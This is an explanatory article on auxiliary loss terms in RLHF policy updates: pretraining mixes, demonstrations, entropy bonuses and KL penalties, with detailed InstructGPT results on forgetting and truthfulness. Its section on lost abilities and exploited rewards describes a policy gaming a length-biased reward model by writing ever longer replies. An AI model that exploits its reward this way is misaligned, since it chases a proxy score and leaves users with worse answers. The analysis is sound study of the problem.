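# Auxiliary losses in RLHF policy updates

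## What an RLHF policy update optimizes and where extra loss terms enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on human judgments of its output. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict those comparisons, and an optimizer then adjusts the first model so that the second scores its responses higher. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because it defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Developers often add other terms, called auxiliary losses, to the loss that drives this adjustment. These may reward the policy for predicting ordinary text, for reproducing demonstrations (responses written by a human or a stronger model for the policy to imitate), or for spreading its probability over more possible next words.

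*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a model that can follow requests, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the first model against the reward model. The best-known example is InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built from OpenAI's GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They used about 13,000 prompts for the supervised first step, 33,000 for the reward model, and 31,000 without human labels for reinforcement learning.

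### The reward-driven term

A reward model $r(x,y)$ takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and every pair within a ranking served as a comparison. If $y_w$ is the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ the other, the loss on that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A lead of 1 in reward therefore amounts to a prediction that people will prefer that response about 73% of the time. Only differences in reward enter the loss, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores until the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero.

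In the reinforcement learning step the policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, receives a prompt and samples a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The reward model scores the finished response. Text that the current policy has sampled in this way is on-policy data, as opposed to fixed text from elsewhere. The optimizer then follows the policy gradient,

$$g_{\text{reward}}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big].$$

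Here $A_t$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the outcome was than expected at that point in the response. A positive advantage raises the probability of the token and a negative one lowers it. Computing the advantage requires an estimate of the expected outcome, which in the InstructGPT setup comes from a separate network, the value function.

Most RLHF work after 2019 used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO takes several gradient steps on each batch of samples, which is economical but risky, since the policy drifts away from the version that produced the samples. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of a token under the current policy divided by its probability under the version that sampled it. PPO maximizes

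$$J_{\text{PPO}}=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\varepsilon=0.2$, if a token had probability 0.10 when sampled and has a positive advantage, raising its probability above 0.12 brings no further gain in the objective. On seven simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalized score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty. Clipping restrains how far the policy moves within one batch, but it doesn't limit how far the policy can move over thousands of batches. It also applies only to the reward-driven term, so it doesn't restrain any loss that a developer adds.

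*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which keeps the clipped ratio but drops the value function. The policy samples a group of responses to one prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When every response in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, so only the other terms in the loss can update the policy on that prompt.

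The charge for long-run drift is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and in RLHF the comparison is with a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the supervised model from the first step. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, subtracted it from the reward:

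$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\ell(x,y).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\ell(x,y)$ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the penalty is $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations usually apply the reward model's score at the end of the response and spread the KL penalty over its tokens. In that form, the penalty is part of the reward-driven term, and auxiliary losses are added to that term.

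### The general loss and its gradients

With all three kinds of auxiliary term present, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{reward}}+\lambda_{\text{pre}}L_{\text{pre}}+\lambda_{\text{demo}}L_{\text{demo}}-\lambda_{\text{ent}}H,$$

where $L_{\text{reward}}$ is the negative of the PPO or GRPO objective and each $\lambda$ is a weight that the developer sets. Few training runs use every term. InstructGPT's main models had only the pretraining term, a combination that Ouyang and colleagues named PPO-ptx. The 2017 PPO paper already had a loss of this general shape, with an entropy bonus and an error term for the value function. The value term trains the predictor of reward, and it changes the policy only where the two share parameters.

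The pretraining loss is the ordinary language-modeling loss, the negative log-probability of a document $z$ from a general corpus. Minimizing it moves the parameters along

$$g_{\text{pre}}=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z_t\mid z_{<t})\Big].$$

The demonstration loss has the same form, except that the policy sees a prompt and the loss covers only the response $y^*$ that the demonstrator gave:

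$$g_{\text{demo}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^*)\sim D_{\text{demo}}}\Big[\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*_t\mid x,y^*_{<t})\Big].$$

In robotics and game playing, where the targets are actions, researchers call this behavior cloning.

Both of these supervised gradients are policy gradients with the advantage $A_t$ fixed at 1 and the expectation taken over a fixed dataset instead of the policy's samples. Like $g_{\text{reward}}$, they use the gradient of a token's log-probability given the preceding tokens. *DeepSeekMath* therefore puts supervised training, PPO and GRPO into one formula, with a "gradient coefficient" of 1 for supervised data and $A_t$ for PPO. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives the same equivalence starting from reinforcement learning, by setting every reward to +1 and holding the data distribution fixed and independent of the model.

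In this equivalence, the supervised term's coefficient is never negative, so the term never singles out a bad response to make it less likely. A policy gradient with normalized rewards does this to responses that score below the average, as *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) points out. Other responses do lose probability when a demonstration gains it, since probabilities sum to one, but this does not depend on how good those responses are. The supervised coefficient also does not fall as the policy gets better at a prompt. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a defect and subtracts the policy's current success probability from the coefficient of 1, so that demonstrations of things the policy can already do count for less.

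There is a second way to write the supervised gradient, which *GFT* (2026) derives through importance sampling (reweighting samples from one distribution to compute an average under another). For a single demonstration $y^*$ to a prompt,

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right].$$

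Suppose the policy gives a demonstration a probability of one in a million. To have the same average effect as training on that demonstration, reinforcement learning would have to give that response a reward of a million and every other response zero, and it would need about a million samples on average to produce the response once. The two kinds of training are therefore interchangeable only in theory. A demonstration can supply behavior that the policy would almost never produce by sampling, but it can also push the policy strongly toward text to which it assigns very low probability.

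*DeepSeekMath* reports a fairly clean test of how much the source of the data matters, apart from the coefficient, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model and two mathematics benchmarks. One run trained on correct answers sampled in advance from the supervised model, and another on correct answers sampled from the policy as it trained. Both gave correct answers a coefficient of 1 and wrong ones 0. The runs performed about equally early in training, when the two sources of answers were nearly the same, but the run on fresh samples later did much better. GRPO, which also makes wrong answers less likely, did better still. These results come from one small model on problems with checkable answers and may not carry over to open-ended conversation, but they suggest that on-policy sampling and negative coefficients each provide a benefit that a supervised loss on fixed data lacks.

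The entropy bonus is of another kind, because it has no target text. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. At a given prefix $s$ (the prompt plus the tokens so far) it is $H=-\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, summed over all possible next tokens $a$. Since the probabilities always sum to one, its gradient simplifies to

$$\nabla_\theta H=\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\big(-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-H\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big].$$

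This too is a policy gradient, with an advantage equal to the token's surprisal, $-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, minus the average surprisal, which is the entropy. For a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, so the likely token has an advantage of −0.22 and the unlikely one has +1.98. The bonus therefore raises the probability of rare tokens whether or not they are good. It is meant to prevent entropy collapse, a rapid fall in entropy during training after which the policy samples few distinct responses.

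The terms differ most in the text on which they act.

| Term | Text it acts on | Source of that text | Coefficient on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Responses to training prompts | Current policy | Advantage, positive or negative |
| Pretraining | General documents, without a task prompt | Authors of the corpus | 1 |
| Demonstrations | Responses to prompts | A human or a stronger model | 1 |
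| Entropy bonus | Prefixes within responses to training prompts | Current policy | Surprisal minus average surprisal |

A pretraining loss on encyclopedia articles can affect how the policy answers a customer's question only because the policy uses the same parameters for both. A demonstration loss acts on responses, the same kind of text the reward scores, and if the prompts are similar, the two gradients can oppose each other at individual tokens. The entropy bonus applies to whatever responses the policy generates, including ones that no dataset contains, but it does not depend on their quality.

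### The entropy bonus inside the KL penalty

Developers who consider an entropy bonus usually have a KL penalty already, and the two overlap. By definition the divergence of the policy from the reference model is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the difference in log-probability. Multiplying by $-\beta$ and separating the two logarithms gives

$$-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})
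=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

$$=\beta\,H(\pi_\theta)+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The first term is an entropy bonus of weight $\beta$. The second rewards responses that are likely under the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues made this observation in 2019, when RLHF was first applied to language models, writing that their penalty "plays the role of an entropy bonus". *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, gives the same reason for including the penalty.

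Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that a policy that maximizes reward alone ends up placing all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. They stress that this happens even when the reward is perfect and exploration is complete, so it is a separate problem from errors in the reward. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, rescaled to sum to one.

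An entropy bonus alone also prevents the collapse, but it produces a different optimal policy. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) compares the two rewards, whose formulas differ only by the reference model's log-probability. Without that term, the optimum is proportional to $\exp(r/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the weight of the bonus, so any two strings of tokens with the same reward are equally likely. Suppose there are only two possible responses, one with reward 1 that the reference model produces 1% of the time, and one with reward 0 that it produces the other 99%. With both weights at 0.5, the first response has a probability of about 7% under the KL-penalized optimum and 88% under the entropy-only optimum. The KL penalty has therefore held back an improvement if the reward of 1 is correct, but if it is an error of the reward model, the entropy bonus has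 done little to limit its effect.

The entropy bonus and the KL penalty also depend differently on length. The entropy of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so a policy can increase it by writing more, which is why Çağatan and Akgün divided their bonus by response length. Under the KL penalty, an extra token contributes, on average, $-\beta$ times the divergence at that position, which is never positive.

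GRPO takes the KL term out of the reward and puts it directly into the loss. *DeepSeekMath* gives the resulting gradient, in which each sampled token has an additional coefficient of $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta-1)$. Averaged over the policy's choice of next token, the added term equals $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)]$, which is the gradient of a supervised loss on tokens drawn from the reference model. This corresponds to the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, so the identity above does not apply. The term still holds the policy near the reference, which tends to keep entropy up, but two training runs described as using "a KL penalty of $\beta$" may be penalizing different divergences.

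### Lost abilities and exploited rewards

RLHF can damage a model in two quite different ways, and developers have offered auxiliary losses as a remedy for both.

The first is the loss of abilities. Ouyang and colleagues found that after RLHF their models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They called this an alignment tax, meaning a loss of performance on other tasks caused by alignment training. One possible cause is forgetting, in which training on new data overwrites what the model learned earlier. Forgetting also happens outside RLHF, and *DeepSeekMath* reports a case from continued pretraining. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on code solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test. After further training on mathematics alone, it solved 12.2%, the same as before the extra code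 training. A model trained on code and mathematics mixed together solved 29.3%. Mixing in earlier data is a form of replay, which means continuing to train on data from an earlier stage, or on samples from the earlier model, to prevent forgetting.

The second kind of damage comes from the reward. The reward model's score is a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for the quality that developers care about. The gold reward is a better measure of that quality, such as careful human judgment. Human judgment was too expensive at the scale Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, so they used one large reward model as the gold standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it.

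A preference for length is a familiar flaw in proxies. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers edited summaries to improve them, and where the improvement made a summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time. People preferred it 76.4% of the time. To see how such a bias plays out, imagine a reward model whose score equals the true quality of a response plus 0.01 for every word:

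| Response | Gold reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 words, too brief | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 words, complete | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 300 words, repetitive | 1.5 | 4.5 |

As the policy's responses lengthen from 20 words to 100, the proxy reward and the gold reward both rise, and training appears to work. From 100 to 300 words, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. This second stage is reward overoptimization, which means training past the point where further gains in proxy reward lower gold reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it in nearly the same words.

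Reward exploitation is a broader term. It covers behavior that earns proxy reward through the proxy's errors rather than through the quality the proxy should measure. It can begin well before gold reward starts to fall. In the example, the policy gains 1.8 points on the way to 100 words, and 0.8 of those points come from the bias. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between proxy and gold scores as a sign of how far a policy has exploited its reward model. They show that if the proxy's errors were only independent, well-behaved noise, the gap would widen while gold reward kept rising. A falling gold score is therefore enough to show a problem, but exploitation can occur without it.

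None of the auxiliary terms corrects the 0.01 per word. Demonstrations of about 100 words would make answers of that length more likely, at least on similar prompts, and a KL penalty would penalize the 300-word answer according to how rarely the reference model wrote such answers. General documents contain no graded answers, so a pretraining loss could preserve the policy's French while its replies kept getting longer. For each term, the question is therefore whether adding it preserves abilities, limits exploitation of the reward, or does neither.

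## Mixing pretraining text into the update, as InstructGPT did

Ouyang and colleagues introduced the pretraining term to RLHF with InstructGPT, mixing GPT-3's training text into the updates to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of ability that RLHF can cause. Some later systems used a similar term. The InstructGPT paper's appendices give the settings, every model's scores and side experiments in enough detail to work out how much of the lost ability came back and what the trade-offs were.

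### The objective and a single update

In the notation of the general loss, with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda_{\text{pre}}$, PPO-ptx maximizes

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $R(x,y)$ is again the reward model's score minus the KL penalty. The first average is over customers' prompts and the policy's responses to them. The second is over documents $z$ drawn at random from GPT-3's training dataset. With $\gamma=0$, the formula is the objective for the comparison models, which the paper calls PPO.

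Reinforcement learning began from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for two epochs on the labelers' demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in. The same checkpoint served as the reference for the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues also tried starting points with 0% and 50% pretraining text. Only the 10% version stood out in human ratings, though they judged that PPO was not very sensitive to the choice. The plain PPO models therefore also had pretraining text mixed into their fine-tuning, and they differ from the PPO-ptx models only in the reinforcement learning stage.

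One cycle of that training went as follows:

1. The policy sampled a response to each of 512 prompts. One prompt with one response is an episode.
2. A reward model with 6 billion parameters scored the responses. The KL penalty had a weight of $\beta=0.02$, and the value function was the same size as the reward model.
3. The training program split the 512 episodes at random into eight minibatches of 64 and used each of them once.
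4. For each minibatch, it computed the PPO gradient on the 64 episodes and then the language-modeling gradient on 512 documents, eight for every episode. It multiplied the second gradient by $\gamma=27.8$ and added both into the same buffer.
5. The optimizer took one step along the sum.

A full run had 256,000 episodes, split into 500 batches and 4,000 minibatch updates. Each update used 64 episodes and 512 pretraining documents, for a total of about 2 million documents. Each of the 31,000 prompts came up roughly eight times. The models had a context window of about 2,000 tokens, and responses could be at most 1,000 tokens long. At these maximum lengths, the policy would have trained on about 4 billion tokens of pretraining text and 256 million tokens of its own responses.

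The gradients from the documents and the reward differ in size before weighting, so a weight of 27.8 does not mean that the documents mattered 28 times as much as the reward. The documents' gradient is small at the start because GPT-3 had already learned to predict such text. A change that helps with one document tends to hurt with another, and the average over many documents is close to zero. This average grows as the reward pushes the policy away from its starting point, so the term should act somewhat like a spring, pulling harder the further the policy moves. The gradients of single documents are not close to zero even at the start, however, and $\gamma$ multiplies their random variation along with their average, which is presumably why the method needs so many documents per episode.

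The effect of $\gamma$ also depends on the optimizer. Ouyang and colleagues used Adam, which rescales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. Multiplying both the reward and pretraining gradients by ten would leave the steps about the same, so their ratio matters more than their size. Raising $\gamma$ gives the pretraining documents a larger share of a step whose length hardly changes, so the model learns the reward more slowly, even where the two gradients do not conflict.

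### How much ability came back

The effect of the mix is clearest in the scores of the largest models, which have 175 billion parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt also includes some solved examples. The last column shows the gain from plain PPO to PPO-ptx as a percentage of the drop from GPT-3 to plain PPO, so 100% means the mix recovered the whole drop.

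| Benchmark | Prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Few-shot | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 | 101% |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Zero-shot | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 | 78% |
| DROP (F1) | Few-shot | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 | 74% |
| DROP (F1) | Zero-shot | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 | 15% |
| French to English (BLEU) | Few-shot | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 | 76% |
| French to English (BLEU) | Zero-shot | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 | 69% |
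| QuAC (F1) | Few-shot | 45.38 | 36.00 | 46.99 | 117% |
| QuAC (F1) | Zero-shot | 42.55 | 34.52 | 41.60 | 88% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Few-shot | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 | 191% |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | Zero-shot | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 | 168% |
| Winograd schemas (% correct) | Few-shot | 79.8 | 65.4 | 78.8 | 93% |
| Winograd schemas (% correct) | Zero-shot | 74.0 | 68.3 | 73.1 | 84% |

SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC contain questions about a passage. Some SQuADv2 questions have no answer in the passage, DROP questions require counting or comparing, and QuAC questions come in a series, as in a conversation. F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the expected one, and BLEU measures a similar overlap for translations. In HellaSwag, the model must identify the most likely continuation of a text, and in Winograd schemas, the noun a pronoun refers to. The percentages for HellaSwag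 are large because plain PPO fell only three or four points behind GPT-3, while mixing in pretraining text added about six. The Winograd test has only 104 questions, so one answer changes the score by about a point.

Plain PPO equaled or beat GPT-3 on two other benchmarks, one for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and one for deciding whether one statement follows from another. RLHF affected GPT-3's abilities unevenly, so an average over all the benchmarks would hide the large drops in translation and reading comprehension.

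Ouyang and colleagues used DROP and SQuADv2 to test values of $\gamma$, so good scores on those two partly reflect tuning. Translation and QuAC are better evidence, and there the mix recovered 69% to 117% of the lost performance. This is a strong result because the mix contained no dedicated translation or question-answering exercises, only whatever GPT-3's training text happened to include.

The mix helped less on zero-shot tests, most clearly with the smaller models. On zero-shot SQuADv2, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 45.37 with plain PPO and 45.46 with the mix, against 51.97 for GPT-3 of the same size. At 6 billion parameters, the scores were 47.42 and 47.23, against 58.66. On zero-shot DROP, the mix lowered the 6-billion-parameter model's score from 12.34 to 10.64. On few-shot SQuADv2, the mix brought the same two models nearly back to GPT-3's score or above it.

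The form of the answers may be part of the explanation. In the paper's DROP example, the question is which age group had the second most people, and the expected answer is "25 to 44". A full sentence containing those words is correct, but its F1 falls below one half because most of its words do not match. Solved examples demonstrate that a bare phrase is enough. Without them, a model trained to give helpful replies may well write a sentence, and general web text would do little to break that habit. The scores of a 175-billion-parameter model with only supervised training on demonstrations fit this account. On DROP, it scored 15.79 zero-shot, far below GPT-3, but 35.85 with examples, slightly above GPT-3. Plain PPO's few-shot score of 27.78 fits less well, so reinforcement learning probably did some damage beyond changing the form of the answers.

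That supervised model appears in the paper's table as SFT (supervised fine-tuning), and readers can easily mistake it for the policy before reinforcement learning. The SFT models made 16 passes over the demonstrations, apparently with no pretraining text. Reinforcement learning started from the two-pass version with 10% pretraining text, which the table omits. At 1.3 billion parameters, the SFT model is 12 points below GPT-3 on few-shot SQuADv2 and also below it on DROP, whereas a plot of PPO-ptx training at the same size starts above GPT-3 on both. The difference between the SFT and PPO columns therefore does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning. Comparing PPO with PPO-ptx isolates the effect of the mix, apart from differences in learning rate that arise because Ouyang and colleagues picked the best-rated checkpoint of each kind.

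### What the sweeps found

Most of the side experiments used the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which takes little enough compute to train many times. In the first, Ouyang and colleagues varied $\gamma$ and tracked DROP, SQuADv2 and the reward on held-out prompts. Values of 20 or more recovered the losses on both benchmarks. The reward fell as $\gamma$ rose, though the reduction was small around the chosen value of 27.8. That value seemed to work at all three model sizes, although some tasks were more sensitive to $\gamma$ than others. In the table of scores, however, the recovery at $\gamma=27.8$ appears only in the few-shot format, where the finished 1.3-billion-parameter model came within two points of GPT-3 on both benchmarks. It regained nothing in the zero-shot format.

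The obvious alternative to mixing in pretraining text is a stronger KL penalty, which needs no extra data. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to zero, used GPT-3 as the reference model, and raised $\beta$ in steps to 2.0, a hundred times the default. Performance on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply at high values of $\beta$. Using the starting checkpoint as the reference model gave similar results.

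When the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce a response, the default $\beta$ of 0.02 subtracts 0.046 units from the reward. A reward lead of that size corresponds to a predicted human preference of 51%. Raising $\beta$ to 2.0 subtracts 4.6 units, equivalent to a preference of 99%. A penalty this large lets the policy improve its replies to customers only slightly, and it still did not restore reading comprehension.

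Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of pretraining data is critical for keeping GPT-3's abilities. The KL penalty is computed on responses to the training prompts, and more than 96% of that dataset was in English. A change that ruins French translation but leaves English replies alone therefore barely increases the penalty, but it does raise the loss on any French in the pretraining corpus.

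The comparison doesn't quite prove the conclusion, because the two remedies also differ in a second way. The KL penalty reaches the policy as part of a reward, through a noisy estimate based on sampled responses, whereas the pretraining term supplies a direct gradient for every token of every document. The pretraining term might have worked better for either reason. A run that penalized divergence from GPT-3 on the pretraining documents, with a direct gradient, could separate the two explanations, but the sweep didn't include one. The comparison is still useful to a developer with these two options, because no setting of the KL penalty did what the mix did on this model. The mix did not make the penalty redundant, since the penalty's coefficient still needed tuning.

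Another experiment held $\gamma$ fixed and varied the number of documents per episode. This changes how accurately each update estimates the gradient of the pretraining term, but not the average gradient. With four documents per episode, the loss on pretraining text often rose throughout training, despite the term meant to keep it down. With 32, preliminary runs got better human ratings, but training took several times as long. The compromise was eight, which doubled training time compared with plain PPO. If the documents are independent draws, the random variation in the estimate shrinks with the square root of their number, so going from four to eight cuts it by about 30%, and going from eight to 32 halves it.

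Mixing in pretraining text doubled the training time, but the reinforcement learning run was small compared with pretraining. Training the largest PPO-ptx model took 60 petaflop/s-days (one is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), while pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640. If computation grew in proportion to time, the mix accounted for about 30 of the 60, or less than 1% of the computation used in pretraining. These figures are from 2022 and a short run of reinforcement learning. For a developer who uses much more computation on reinforcement learning, doubling the length of the run would add more.

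Mixing in pretraining text also made PPO less sensitive to the learning rate. In a search from 2.55 × 10⁻⁶ to 2.55 × 10⁻⁵ at 1.3 and 6 billion parameters, every plain PPO run above 8.05 × 10⁻⁶ diverged. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference. One possibility is that the pretraining text keeps supplying a useful gradient after the policy's own samples become incoherent. Another is that the text takes up part of each step, so the reward changes the policy less at a given learning rate. If the second explanation is right, that smaller change may also account for part of the protection against forgetting, and plain PPO with a lower learning rate or an earlier stop would be a fairer baseline.

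Ouyang and colleagues extended the standard PPO-ptx run from 256,000 episodes to 512,000, with three random seeds. The 1.3-billion-parameter model started out above GPT-3 on DROP and SQuADv2 and ended slightly below it on both. By then the policy had trained on about 4 million documents, and the weight of the pretraining term, $\gamma$, had never changed. This gives some support to the view that a fixed-weight term pulls the policy back toward its starting point but doesn't guarantee a minimum level of any particular ability. A value of $\gamma$ that passes a test at 256,000 episodes may therefore fail it at 512,000. Ouyang and colleagues did not find training the small model beyond 256,000 episodes helpful, so the longer run had no benefit to offset this loss.

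### The cost in truthfulness

*TruthfulQA* (2021) is a benchmark of questions about popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Its designers chose questions that the standard language-modeling objective gives models no incentive to answer correctly, and they expected models trained on that objective to repeat the misconceptions. PPO-ptx adds the same objective back into the update, so a decline on this benchmark is to be expected.

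Ouyang and colleagues posed TruthfulQA's 817 questions in three formats. The first put six sample questions and answers before the real question. The second gave an instruction to answer carefully and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The third combined the two. The scores are the fraction of answers that models trained for the task judged both true and informative.

| Format | Parameters | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
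|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample questions | 1.3 billion | 0.193 | 0.524 | 0.285 |
| Sample questions | 6 billion | 0.186 | 0.574 | 0.464 |
| Sample questions | 175 billion | 0.251 | 0.752 | 0.689 |
| Instruction | 1.3 billion | 0.212 | 0.559 | 0.339 |
| Instruction | 6 billion | 0.212 | 0.187 | 0.350 |
| Instruction | 175 billion | 0.226 | 0.382 | 0.494 |
| Both | 1.3 billion | 0.218 | 0.789 | 0.242 |
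| Both | 6 billion | 0.267 | 0.704 | 0.399 |
| Both | 175 billion | 0.242 | 0.588 | 0.315 |

With sample questions, plain PPO raised the smallest model from 0.193 to 0.524. Mixing in pretraining text removed 72% of that gain, and only 13% of the largest model's gain. In the combined format, however, the largest model lost 79% of its gain, so large models do not always escape the problem.

PPO-ptx gave answers that were both true and informative more often than plain PPO in two of the nine comparisons, both with the instruction alone. In those two, plain PPO often declined to comment, which counts as true but not informative. At 6 billion parameters, 93% of plain PPO's answers were true but only 19% were also informative, compared with 73% and 35% for PPO-ptx. PPO-ptx gave true answers less often than plain PPO in all nine comparisons.

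Ouyang and colleagues note in their acknowledgments that the automatic scores overstated the gains of the PPO models, so the size of the drop from 0.524 to 0.285 is doubtful. Human raters found small but significant improvements in truthfulness over GPT-3, except in the smallest PPO-ptx model, which did slightly worse than GPT-3 of the same size.

A term that retains pretrained behavior presumably retains its faults too. Ouyang and colleagues warn that the mix "may make certain undesirable behaviors more likely" if the pretraining data contains them. Other measures in their tables support this. CrowS-Pairs tests how evenly a model divides its probability between two sentences that differ in the group they describe, on a scale where 1 means no preference. With no instruction in the prompt, the 175-billion-parameter models scored 0.410 for GPT-3, 0.326 for plain PPO and 0.413 for PPO-ptx. On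 Winogender, a similar test with gendered pronouns, the scores were 0.735, 0.618 and 0.737. An automatic measure of toxicity, where lower is better, gave 0.228, 0.213 and 0.228 at 1.3 billion parameters. On all three measures, the mix returned the policy almost exactly to GPT-3's score, which was an improvement over plain PPO on the two measures of bias and a slight loss on toxicity.

The resemblance to GPT-3 disappears once the prompt contains an instruction to be respectful. With that instruction, the CrowS-Pairs scores at 175 billion parameters are 0.362 for GPT-3, 0.270 for plain PPO and 0.243 for PPO-ptx. The policy seems to have learned to satisfy both terms by responding one way to text that resembles a document and another way to text that resembles a request. That would explain why RLHF and the mix coexist as well as they do. It would also mean that GPT-3's faults come back mainly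 on prompts that look like ordinary web text, such as a list of questions with short answers. No experiment in the paper tests this conjecture directly.

Another explanation for the truthfulness results is that plain PPO had learned from the reward to be more truthful, and the mix may have reduced how much it learned, whatever the documents contained. Ouyang and colleagues suggest filtering toxic content out of the mix or adding synthetic instructions to it. Filtering makes sense if the content of the documents is to blame, although a toxicity filter would leave most popular misconceptions in place, because false claims about coughing and heart attacks aren't toxic. If the mix only reduced learning from the reward, cleaner documents would not help, and the developer would have to lower $\gamma$ or train for longer. Comparing two runs with the same $\gamma$, one on ordinary text and one on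 text with the misconceptions removed, would show which explanation is right.

Scores on CrowS-Pairs and Winogender return almost exactly to GPT-3's, which favors the first explanation, at least for those measures. A policy that had only learned less from the reward should have stayed close to its supervised starting point, not to GPT-3. This inference is uncertain, because the starting point was also trained on some pretraining text and the table doesn't include its scores.

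In the main evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues report that adding the pretraining mix caused no large change in labelers' preferences, and the labelers' ratings hardly varied with the value of $\gamma$. On prompts that customers had written for the original GPT-3, PPO-ptx did slightly worse at the larger sizes. These results are reassuring about everyday usefulness, but the labelers were judging replies to customers' requests. About 57% of those requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, only about 18% were for classification or question answering, and very few involved French. Ratings on such prompts could hardly reflect the loss of 13 BLEU points in translation or its partial recovery, so a team that relied on them alone would have had no reason to add the pretraining term.

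## Deciding whether a training run needs protection against forgetting

Mixing in pretraining text doubled the length of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage and made its answers less truthful. A developer therefore has good reason to check whether a run causes forgetting before adding a retention term, an auxiliary loss intended to preserve abilities. The simplest check is to do a pilot run without the term and compare the resulting model with the checkpoint from which reinforcement learning began. More recent experiments suggest that many runs would show little or no forgetting.

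### What each measurement can miss

The most direct evidence of forgetting is a lower score on tasks that the reward does not cover. These scores are noisy. A score of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 points on a test of 1,000 questions and 4 points on a test of 100. The scores also cover only the abilities someone thought to test, some of which matter more than others. Ouyang and colleagues argued that public benchmarks do not reflect how customers use language models.

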